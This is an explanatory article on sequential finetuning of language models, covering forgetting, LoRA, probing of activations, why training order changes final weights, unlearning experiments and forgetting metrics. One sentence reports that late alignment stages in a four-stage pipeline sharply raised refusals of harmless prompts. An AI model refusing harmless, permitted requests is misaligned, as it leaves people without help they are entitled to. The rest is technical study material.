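# Sequential finetuning and what remains of earlier training stages in a model's activations

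## Finetuning in stages, and three meanings of "recoverable"

Sequential finetuning means further training a pretrained language model on several datasets, one after another, usually without returning to the earlier ones. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining sets those weights using a very large body of general text. Finetuning then adjusts them using a much smaller dataset with a narrower purpose, such as teaching the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Training on one dataset is called a stage, and D1, D2 and so on stand for the datasets in order. Later stages can damage what earlier ones taught, but they seldom erase it completely, and they may leave a record of the sequence. In *Fresh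 in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that the order of six finetuning stages is readable along a single direction in a model's internal activity.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the open model of the same name. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering, and one on 50 or 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model can handle. The finetuning stages came next: supervised finetuning, in which the model imitates example answers; direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more probable; and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

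A team that adapts such a model might teach it instructions, then facts about its own field, then safety, then step-by-step reasoning. Published pipelines can be longer. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage Amazon recipe that goes from supervised finetuning through reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use to a last stage on open-ended quality. They put the stages with rewards that are hardest to game first, but they say this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, their model scored 67.8 after the coding-agent stage and 65.6 at the end of the pipeline, a small loss that may be partly noise. On Multi-challenge, a test of long conversations, the score rose from 55.8 after the instruction-following stage to 65.8 at the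 end, although no later stage targeted it.

Safety also rises and falls between stages. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks twelve checkpoints of the smaller Olmo 3 model. On one benchmark, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% before finetuning to 3.9% at the end of the chat branch and 7.6% at the end of the reasoning branch. Both final rates were higher than the chat branch's rate right after supervised finetuning. In the four-stage pipeline of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the late alignment stages sharply raised refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

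In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen coined the term "catastrophic interference" for the harm that later training can do to earlier learning. They taught a small network to add one to single digits, then to add two. After one round of training on adding two, it no longer added one correctly. The effect is now also called "catastrophic forgetting".

### Full finetuning and LoRA

Full finetuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the pretrained weights and learns a small correction to them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Their shared inner dimension is the rank, r. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072, less than one percent of that. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) sets out the hypothesis behind the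 method, which is that finetuning changes the weights in a low-rank way, so a low-rank correction loses little. In a sequence of stages, one can keep training the same correction, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues did in their LoRA runs, or add a new one for each stage.

LoRA's reputation for forgetting less than full finetuning may partly reflect how much each method learns and which learning rates are compared. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports average forgetting of 19.9% under full finetuning and 0.6% under LoRA for the language model BERT on a series of tasks. But the fully finetuned model finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so the LoRA model must have learned less and had less to forget. LoRA's advantage in forgetting seems to disappear when both methods learn the same amount. In *Collaborative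 Parameter Learning* (2026), full finetuning and LoRA learned 27.1% and 27.4% of a set of medical questions and forgot 46.5% and 50.4%, respectively. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) traces LoRA's reputation to comparisons at a single learning rate (the size of each training step). At a lower rate, there was always a fully finetuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

### Activations, probes and centroids

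A typical tokenizer splits the sentence "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." into eight tokens, including the full stop. At each layer, the network computes a vector of perhaps 2,048 numbers for each token position. These vectors are the activations, and a model with 16 layers produces 128 of them for this sentence. In models that process text from left to right, the vector at "Tokyo" can depend only on "The city of Tokyo", while the vector at the full stop can depend on the whole sentence.

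It therefore matters which activations one examines. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) saved a model's activations on a true statement, that Toronto is in Canada, and pasted them one at a time into a run on a false one, that Chicago is in Canada. This shifted the model's answer towards "true" at three groups of places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They judged that the statement's truth value was most likely represented in the second group.

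A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's activations to test whether some property can be read from them. For each activation h, it computes a score w·h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Researchers usually fit w and b with logistic regression, which adjusts them to separate the two classes in the training examples as well as possible.

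A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations over all test inputs from each stage's dataset, then subtract one stage's average, or centroid, from another's. The result is the difference-of-means direction, which points from the middle of one cloud of activations to the middle of the other. The dot product of any activation with this direction measures how far along it the activation lies. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that this amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, if the clouds are assumed to spread equally in every direction.

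*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate real clouds of activations better than the difference of means, because it uses every point and not only the two averages. But if the activations also vary along a second feature, at an angle to the one of interest, logistic regression tilts its direction away from the feature of interest to cancel the interference. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate on true and false statements, but intervening along the difference-of-means directions had more effect on the model's answers.

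### What an accuracy figure means

Probe accuracy is an awkward scale, because equal steps in it do not correspond to equal distances between the clouds. Suppose that along the probe's direction each of two classes forms a bell curve with the same spread (standard deviation) s, that the centres lie a distance d apart, and that both classes have equally many items. The best threshold is halfway between the centres. An item falls on the wrong side only if it strays more than d/2 from its own centre towards the other, so the probability of a right answer is

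accuracy = Φ(d / 2s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable comes out below z. Turned round, d = 2s × Φ⁻¹(accuracy). For 90% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and the gap is about 2.56 spreads. For 63% it is about 0.66 spreads, and for 50% it is zero.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues report just over 90% accuracy in telling first-stage from last-stage items, which fell to about 63% after long further training on all the data shuffled together. Under the bell-curve assumption, the gap between the two groups shrank by roughly three quarters.

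When the two curves are 0.66 spreads apart, they overlap so much that a single item is only weak evidence of which stage it came from. Averaging over many items makes the difference much clearer. With 1,600 independent items per stage, the standard error of each centroid along that direction is 1/40 of a spread, so the gap is nearly nineteen times the standard error of the difference. The centroids can therefore fall in a clean order even when a probe on individual items is wrong more than a third of the time. Activations only roughly follow bell curves, so the conversion is a rough guide.

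### Controls, and the question of use

In a space of 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any 2,000 points perfectly, however they are labelled. Its accuracy on training items is therefore uninformative, and it has to be tested on held-out items. Holding out sentences is not enough, because if the same invented name appears in both the training and test sets under different questions, the probe can memorise names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore split the names themselves, using 80% to train the probe and 20% to test it.

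Training a probe on random labels directly tests whether it can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict it. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real task was much weaker evidence about the representation. The test sentences repeated words from the training sentences, so memorising those words raised a probe's score. Where the test items are all new, a two-way probe's accuracy should fall to 50% with shuffled labels, and accuracy clearly above that suggests a leak between the training and test halves.

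Some of the information a probe can recover comes from the input rather than from anything the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations, and trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The probes did much better than chance at every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer.

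The closest equivalent for finetuning stages is the never-trained baseline, which is the score of the same measure on a model that has not been through that stage. If a probe can tell D1's items from D6's in a model that has seen neither, it has found a surface difference between the datasets. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting test questions in training data, goes further and requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences alone. The probes of Krasheninnikov and colleagues fell to 50% both with shuffled labels and on the model before finetuning.

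Even a probe that passes all of this does not show that the model uses the information the probe decodes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that researchers train the probe separately, after the model, so the probe's success need not be connected to the model's own predictions. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets. Nesting depth could be decoded from the activations, but deleting the directions that carried it had almost no effect. Blocking the network's link from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket, however, cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points.

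However, a small drop in accuracy after a small deletion is poor evidence that a model ignores the information, because other directions may carry it too. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the probe's direction and fitted a new probe to what was left, and the new probe did as well as the old one. For example, if an activation holds the same value twice, as (y, y), a probe may read the first copy, and deleting that copy leaves the second intact. When Jiang kept deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy relative to the intact model, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. The probe's weights don't show whether the model uses the information either. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that the features most closely aligned with a truth probe need not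 be the ones that drive the model's answers.

It is just as easy to read too much into a linear probe's failure. The probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes from whether the information is present.

### Three questions in one word

Suppose a developer uses D2 to teach a model that a person with the invented name "sjdhf" was born in the 1st century BC, along with similar facts about thousands of other names. The developer then trains the model on four more datasets, after which it gives the wrong century when asked about sjdhf. Is the fact recoverable?

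"Recoverable" could mean that the content is still decodable. One can test this by training a fresh probe to read the century of birth from the activations over some of D2's names, then testing it on the others. Wrong answers from the model don't show that the content is gone. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, give the extreme case of a network whose internal features only change places. Performance collapses because the old output layer no longer fits the features, but a new linear classifier would still find all the information.

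"Recoverable" could also mean that the behaviour is restorable. To test this, we can briefly retrain the model on material from D2 and measure how fast the right answers return. Davari and colleagues discuss this property as "fast remembering". Any model can learn a fact by being trained on it, so we have to compare the speed with that of a model that never went through the D2 stage. A stricter test is to retrain on half of the D2 facts and test the model on the other half.

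"Recoverable" could also mean that a probe can read the stage's place in the order. The probe's labels are stage numbers, and it has to classify sjdhf as belonging to D2 or D6, without needing to extract anything about a birth or a century. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that stages are recoverable in this sense, but they say explicitly that they cannot claim models use the signal in ordinary operation.

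None of these answers guarantees another. If the developer had shuffled all six datasets together from the start, every fact might be decodable, but there would be no training order to recover. An activation could also contain information about how recently the model was trained on the name sjdhf, even after every detail about the person was gone.

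## Why the order of the datasets changes the final model

Two models trained on the same examples for the same number of steps can finish with different weights if they see the datasets in a different order. Each stage starts from the weights the previous stage produced and changes them only as much as needed to fit its own dataset. This can happen even in a model with only two weights.

### A model with two weights

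Take a linear model with weights w = (w₁, w₂) that answers an input x = (x₁, x₂) with w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Dataset A holds one example, the input (1, 0) with target output 1. Dataset B holds the input (1, 1) with target output 0. Both weights start at zero, and each stage trains until the model fits its dataset exactly. Many pairs of weights fit a single example, and gradient descent on the squared error stops at the pair nearest to where it started. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, give the resulting update. For one example with target y, it is

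w_new = w_old + x (y − x·w_old) / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the squared length of the input.

Suppose A comes first. The model's answer to (1, 0) is 0 but should be 1, so training on A moves the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The model's answer to B's input, (1, 1), is now 1 but should be 0. The squared length of (1, 1) is 2, so training on B subtracts half of (1, 1) from the weights, and they end at (0.5, −0.5). If B comes first, training on it changes nothing, because zero weights already give the right answer. Training on A then moves the weights to (1, 0), which are the final weights.

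| Training | Final weights | Answer to A's input (target 1) | Answer to B's input (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, then A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Either order, then both together | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Whichever dataset comes first, training on the second damages what the model learned from the first. Anyone who has both datasets can tell which came last, because the model fits only that one exactly. Finetuned language models show related traces in the likelihoods they assign to text.

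Geometrically, each stage projects the current weights onto the set of weights that fit the new dataset, and the result of two projections usually depends on their order. Perpendicular inputs are an exception. If B's example were the input (0, 1) with target 2, training on A would change only w₁, training on B would change only w₂, and both orders would end at (1, 2).

Evron and colleagues prove a general version for two datasets that a single linear model could fit together. Training on the second dataset preserves the model's fit to the first, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the spaces spanned by their inputs is 0 or 90 degrees. Under the same condition the two projections commute, so the order of the datasets doesn't affect the final model. After one pass through both datasets, the worst possible forgetting is greatest at 45 degrees, the angle between (1,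 0) and (1, 1). With a long enough series of datasets, each seen once, they can construct cases in which the model forgets almost everything it learned earlier.

Joint training removes the trace in this example. Only (1, −1) fits both A and B, so training on the two together ends there from either starting point. Larger linear models have many exact fits, but joint training still leads to a single one if the weights start at zero. The weights are then always a weighted sum of training inputs, and only one exact fit of both datasets has that form.

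Joint training removes the effect of order only if it converges. The models trained in the two orders start joint training 0.71 apart. With gradient steps of size 0.1 on half the summed squared error, about 16% of that distance remains after ten joint steps and 0.5% after a hundred. In language models, long training on mixed data has weakened the trace of order without removing it.

### The same effect in a neural network

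A neural network has no such exact formula for a whole stage, but there is one for a single small step. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, derives it from two quantities. The gradient g_A is the direction in which the loss on A rises fastest, and the Hessian H_A is a matrix that describes how this gradient changes as the weights move. A step of size η on A shifts the weights by −ηg_A. B's gradient at the new position is therefore no longer g_B but roughly g_B − ηH_B g_A, and the two steps together lead from θ₀ to

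θ_AB ≈ θ₀ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A.

In the opposite order the last term is η²H_A g_B. Everything else cancels in the difference:

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The order matters because training on A changes the updates that B's examples produce, and vice versa. For the two-weight model, with half the squared error as the loss, the formula gives η²(−1, −1), which points in the same direction as the gap between the two exact-fit endpoints, (−0.5, −0.5).

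Swapping one pair of steps has a very small effect because the effect is proportional to η². Common optimizers such as AdamW make the effect larger because they keep running averages of past gradients. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (2026) shows that these averages make the effect proportional to η instead.

Sweeney (2026), in *Commutator Memory*, used the formula to predict which of two orders would give the lower loss on a third dataset. With one step per dataset, the prediction was right in 98.1% of instruction-tuning cases and 98.9% of preference-tuning cases. With twenty steps per dataset, it was right in 73.1% and 72.2%. In a separate set of 1,020 trials on a Llama model, accuracy fell to 65.3% at fifty steps. Most of these language-model runs trained only two matrices in the last layer. The formula explains where order dependence comes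 from, but it is a weak guide to stages that last for hundreds of steps. Sweeney could also use the weight difference to tell which of two models came from which order in 92% of cases after one step on each dataset, but this signal decayed with further training.

Theorists disagree about which order is best, even for linear models. According to *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025), Bell and Lawrence expected the best results when consecutive tasks are similar. The paper itself studies rules that do roughly the opposite, such as always moving to the task whose solutions lie furthest from the current weights. *Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (2025) notes a practical obstacle to choosing an order this way, since it requires samples from every task in advance.

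### Unlearning after staged training

Models trained in different orders can look alike until someone trains them further. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some of the training data, the forget set, from a finished model. The ideal, which they call retrain equivalence, is a model that behaves like one retrained from scratch without the forget set. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so practical methods are often "local", meaning they use only gradients computed on the forget set.

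Their theory uses linear models again, but each stage is now a ridge regression, which minimises

‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖².

The rows of X are the inputs, y holds the targets, and the second term penalises moving away from the previous stage's weights. Starting from zero, training on A alone gives

θ_A = (X_AᵀX_A + μ_A I)⁻¹ X_Aᵀy_A,

where I is the identity matrix, and θ_B has the same form. The two-stage models are

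θ_AB = (X_BᵀX_B + μ_B I)⁻¹ (X_Bᵀy_B + μ_B θ_A),

θ_BA = (X_AᵀX_A + μ_A I)⁻¹ (X_Aᵀy_A + μ_A θ_B).

As μ approaches zero, these approach the nearest exact fits of the two-weight example. When both values of μ are 1 in that example, training on A then B ends at (1/3, −1/6), while training on B then A ends at (1/2, 0). If the data come from continuous distributions, θ_AB and θ_BA differ with probability one.

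Both models then go through the same unlearning, which is gradient ascent on the forget set's squared error. Let Δ₀ be the difference between their weights at the start and Δ_t the difference after t steps. The forget set's targets push both models equally, so they cancel, leaving

Δ_t = (I + (2η/k) X_UᵀX_U)ᵗ Δ₀,

where X_U holds the k inputs of the forget set. In the directions these inputs span, every step multiplies the difference by more than one. In all other directions it stays as it was. From this Yu and colleagues prove that, from some step onwards, the mean squared gap between the two models' predictions on a large enough test set is at least c(1 + ρ)²ᵗ, where c and ρ are positive constants. The gap grows exponentially. Whatever tolerance one sets, there comes a step after which at most one of the two models can be that close to the retrained one. The theorem doesn't identify which,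 and it allows for both to be far away.

In the two-weight model, the effect of unlearning A depends heavily on the training order. After B then A, the model fits A exactly, so the gradient on A is zero and unlearning doesn't change the model. After A then B, the answer to A's input is off by 0.5, and each gradient ascent step of size 0.1 multiplies that error by 1.2. Ten steps take the answer from 0.5 to about −2.1. This growth limits how well the theorem describes practice, because people stop gradient ascent before it ruins the model. The experiments therefore had to show that the models diverge early.

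Yu and colleagues finetuned five base models, three from the Llama family (1B, 8B and 13B parameters) and two from the Qwen family (1.5B and 14B). Every model went through the same four datasets, using LoRA:

- 4,000 instructions with responses
- 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, from a dataset called TOFU
- 8,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems from GSM8K
- 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests

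The forget set, which consisted of refusals, came first, second, third or fourth in the training order, while the other three datasets kept their relative order. The optimizer restarted at every stage, so its running averages could not carry over from one dataset to the next.

All three unlearning methods make the refusals less probable. Gradient ascent (GA) does so without limit. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes more weakly as a refusal becomes less probable than it was before unlearning, and SimNPO drops that comparison. The forget score is how much the average log probability of the phrase "Sorry, I can not assist you" and about twenty paraphrases falls after one epoch, so a higher score means more forgetting.

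| Model and method | Refusals 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GA | 7.89 | 5.34 | 6.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 1B, NPO | 1.93 | 0.66 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama 1B, SimNPO | 1.05 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B, GA | 14.85 | 7.20 | 8.22 | 2.92 |
| Llama 8B, NPO | 2.18 | 2.21 | 3.45 | 0.68 |
| Llama 8B, SimNPO | 1.79 | 1.65 | 1.73 | 0.67 |
| Llama 13B, GA | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
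| Llama 13B, NPO | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Llama 13B, SimNPO | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GA | 5.33 | 10.08 | 8.14 | 0.55 |
| Qwen 1.5B, NPO | 1.76 | 4.00 | 3.07 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SimNPO | 0.74 | 3.56 | 2.94 | 1.89 |
| Qwen 14B, GA | 0.12 | 1.37 | 2.70 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 14B, NPO | 0.12 | 1.02 | 2.31 | −0.86 |
| Qwen 14B, SimNPO | 0.24 | 0.64 | 1.97 | 0.99 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations, the model that had learned the refusals last forgot them least. For Qwen 14B under GA and NPO, the refusals became more probable in that model. The two exceptions are Qwen 1.5B and Qwen 14B under SimNPO. The paper's text mentions only the 1.5B model, whose score for the last position is still below the average of the four positions, while the 14B model's is slightly above it.

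The table supports a contrast between the last stage and all the others, but the scores do not show that material gets steadily easier to remove as it gets older. Refusals had the highest score in only four combinations when they came first, and in seven when they came third.

Yu and colleagues suggest that a model fits its latest dataset especially closely, partly because the learning rate drops at the end of each stage. That would match the two-weight model, where an exact fit leaves no gradient. But it can't be the whole explanation, because in the two smaller Llama models they found pairs that made nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged once it began. Most of the results in the table come from single runs. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds only for Qwen 1.5B, where the differences between orders were clear in the first few steps and noisier later.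 At other learning rates, the last-stage effect always held for Qwen 1.5B, but it held for a small Llama model only at the higher rates.

The side effects also depended on order. The change in GSM8K accuracy during unlearning varied by over 20% between orders. Under gradient ascent, the spread was 24 percentage points for Llama 13B and 28 for Qwen 14B.

In a smaller experiment, researchers taught Llama 3.2 3B three responses to 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two differently worded agreements to help. They tried all six possible orders, then made the model unlearn one of the agreements. In the two orders that began with that agreement, unlearning it also made the other agreement less probable. In the other four orders, only the unlearned agreement became less probable.

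The order of data within pretraining can have a similar effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two copies of one OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, one on 500 million tokens of web text and the other on the same amount of safety data, then finetuned both identically. Checkpoints with matching scores for instruction following, refusal and capability still diverged when given the same further update. The effect appeared only when the safety data came last, and it nearly vanished when that final portion was tiny compared with the earlier training.

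### Learning order and activations

Researchers had linked learning order to activations before anyone looked for effects of the order of training stages in language models. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two features of a string of binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the last hidden layer's activations.

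The easy feature was learned first, so its larger share of the activations could have come from either its simplicity or its head start. To separate these effects, Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to convergence before adding the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. The gap closed only when they also counted activation patterns that reflected the four hard inputs in any combination, not just their sum. Learning a feature earlier therefore gives it a larger share of the activations, but this explains only part of the difference. *Representation biases* (2025) repeats this conclusion.

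The result applies only loosely to sequential finetuning. These networks kept training on the first feature while they learned the second, whereas a finetuned model is normally not trained on D1 once training on D2 begins. The order effects also looked weaker in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, at least in the layer just before the output.

### Reversing a sequence of finetuning stages

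Order should matter less if the stages cannot overwrite each other's weights. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) reports a test of this on LLaMA 2 7B, with one stage for question answering and one for summarisation. Each stage trained its own adapter blocks (small sets of added weights). Reversing the stages changed the question-answering score from 70.5 to 70.4 and the summarisation score from 40.9 to 40.8. This resembles the case of perpendicular inputs, although nearly equal scores do not prove that both orders produced the same weights.

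In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) finetuned three models of up to a billion parameters to classify central-bank statements, then answer school science questions, then do arithmetic. Each task had 500 examples, and all stages shared one LoRA adapter. A second set of runs used the reverse order. Final accuracy is the average over the three tasks. Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the finetuned and original models' next-token probabilities on a fixed set of prompts, so it measures change in outputs, not activations.

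| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reversed | Drift, original order | Drift, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.320 | 0.407 | 8.02 | 7.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.591 | 0.565 | 3.27 | 3.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.485 | 0.503 | 3.80 | 3.17 |

When the dataset order was reversed, only Gemma's accuracy changed by clearly more than it varied between its three random seeds. Reversal helped Gemma and perhaps Llama, and may have hurt Qwen slightly, so neither order was best for all three. Gemma drifted most in both orders, and arithmetic training increased drift the most wherever it came in the sequence. In the original order, arithmetic training lowered accuracy on arithmetic, possibly because the training answers gave only the final number. In this short sequence with few examples, the choice of model and the content of the tasks affected the final scores more than the order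 did.

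## Measuring forgetting from a model's outputs

Paula and colleagues compared the final accuracies of models trained in two different orders. Final accuracy on a task depends both on how well the model learned the task and on how much of that learning the model kept through the later stages. A model that ends at 50% may have fallen from 90%, or it may never have done better. To tell these cases apart, one has to test the model on every earlier task after every stage.

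### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, put such test results into a matrix. Write a(i, j) for the model's score on task j after stage i, and T for the number of stages. The last row holds the finished model's scores, and the diagonal entries a(j, j) hold each task's score straight after its own stage. Two of their summary figures are

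average accuracy = (1/T) Σ a(T, j), summed over all T tasks,

backward transfer = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [a(T, j) − a(j, j)], summed over tasks 1 to T − 1.

Negative backward transfer means that later stages lowered the scores on earlier tasks. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that a task's score may go on rising after its own stage. Their forgetting measure therefore starts from the best score at any earlier point:

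forgetting = (1/(T − 1)) Σ [max a(i, j) − a(T, j)], summed over tasks 1 to T − 1,

where the maximum runs over stages i = 1 to T − 1. Suppose a model trains on tasks A, B and C in turn:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 0.80 | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | – |
| After stage 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Average accuracy is (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.90)/3 = 0.70. Backward transfer is the mean of 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 and 0.70 − 0.88 = −0.18, which is −0.24. Forgetting is the mean of 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and 0.88 − 0.70 = 0.18, which is 0.29. The two differ in size because training on B raised the score on A from 0.80 to 0.90 before it fell to 0.50. Backward transfer measures the change from 0.80, the score right after training on A, while forgetting measures the drop from the peak of 0.90. When every task peaks right after its own stage, forgetting equals backward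 transfer with the sign reversed.

A peak score may also be partly due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy on D1 stays the same over six stages, but each test score has an independent error of about one percentage point. The best of the first five scores will be about 1.2 points above the true accuracy on average, so the forgetting measure will also average about 1.2 points, even though the model has lost no accuracy.

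Neither formula includes the never-trained baseline. If the model scored 0.45 on task A before any finetuning, stage 1 added 0.35, and only 0.05 of that gain remains at the end. If it scored 0.10, more than half of the gain remains. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract an untrained model's scores only in a third metric, forward transfer, which measures how much earlier stages help with a task before the model is trained on it.

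Backward transfer also rewards poor learning, since a model that learns nothing has nothing to forget. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) pairs it with learning accuracy, the average of the diagonal entries. It follows from the definitions that

average accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer.

In the example, this is 0.86 − 0.16 = 0.70. Readers can therefore use a study's average accuracy and backward transfer to work out how well the model first learned each task.

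Within a single task, gains on some questions can hide losses on others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. They then subtract the number of such flips that guessing would produce. If a model guesses evenly among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a share (1 − accuracy)/(k − 1) of all questions are lucky hits, and the expected share of chance flips is

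[(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1)] × (1 − accuracy after).

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions is 70% before and after a training stage, but 12% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Chance accounts for 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, which leaves 9% forgetting even though average accuracy didn't change. This correction doesn't cover every source of noise. Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so a few answers would flip between two runs of the same model.

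### Loss, divergence and relearning speed

A language model gives a probability to every token of a text, so a researcher can measure forgetting without asking it any questions. The loss on a text of n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens),

and a rise in loss is the same thing as a fall in average log-likelihood. Loss can register changes that accuracy does not. If the probability of the right century of birth falls from 0.60 to 0.40 and no other century exceeds 0.20, the model still answers correctly, but the loss on that answer rises by 0.41.

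Measuring loss also takes little compute, so researchers can follow forgetting step by step. *FOREVER* (2026) tracked loss on earlier tasks while a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on ten further ones. Loss rose fastest at first, by an average of 0.0023 per training step over the first 60 steps, 0.0018 over the next 60 and 0.0010 over the 60 after that. The total rise over the 180 steps was about 0.31, which means that the typical probability of a correct token fell by roughly a quarter.

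But loss also rises when only a model's wording changes. After a stage that teaches one-word answers, "He was born in the 1st century BC" becomes less probable even if the model can still identify the right century. Comparing only the probabilities of the possible answers largely cancels out a general drift in style. For questions with eight possible answers, one can divide the right answer's probability by the total for all eight, giving a share q, and track the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). A subtler problem is that a model may stop producing a pattern long before it loses the ability to use that pattern in its input. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, found that loss on the old kind of text rose early in finetuning, while the model could still use the same patterns when they appeared earlier in its input.

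Part of the measured forgetting may come from words that the new data don't contain. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters during further training. They found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that were rare in the new data. Output embeddings are the weights that turn the last activation into a score for each token. A small change to the optimizer removed 39% to 68% of forgetting in seven of eight settings, on models of up to 12 billion parameters; the eighth was unstable. Editing those embeddings after training instead recovered less than 5% of what the models had forgotten.

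A second measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an earlier version of the model, which Paula and colleagues used to track drift. If p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the earlier and later versions give to each possible next token, it is

KL = Σ p_old × log(p_old / p_new),

averaged over a set of prompts. It needs no right answers, which also means that it can't tell damage from improvement. If the earlier model gave "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the later one gives 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23 whichever answer is correct.

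Even so, *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets of other tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for this relation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a much weaker correlation of 0.52 (R² = 0.27) across its models, methods and datasets, and larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. It estimated divergence from only 100 examples, which would weaken any correlation, but it also notes that the evidence for the stronger relation came mostly from synthetic tasks. Divergence on the new task is probably a useful warning sign of forgetting, but a poor substitute for testing the old tasks.

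Any such comparison also needs a noise floor. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, planned to treat two models as equivalent if their predictions were within 0.03 of each other in Jensen–Shannon distance, a related measure. But models with the same training history and different random seeds were at least 0.040 apart on average, so even they would have failed the test.

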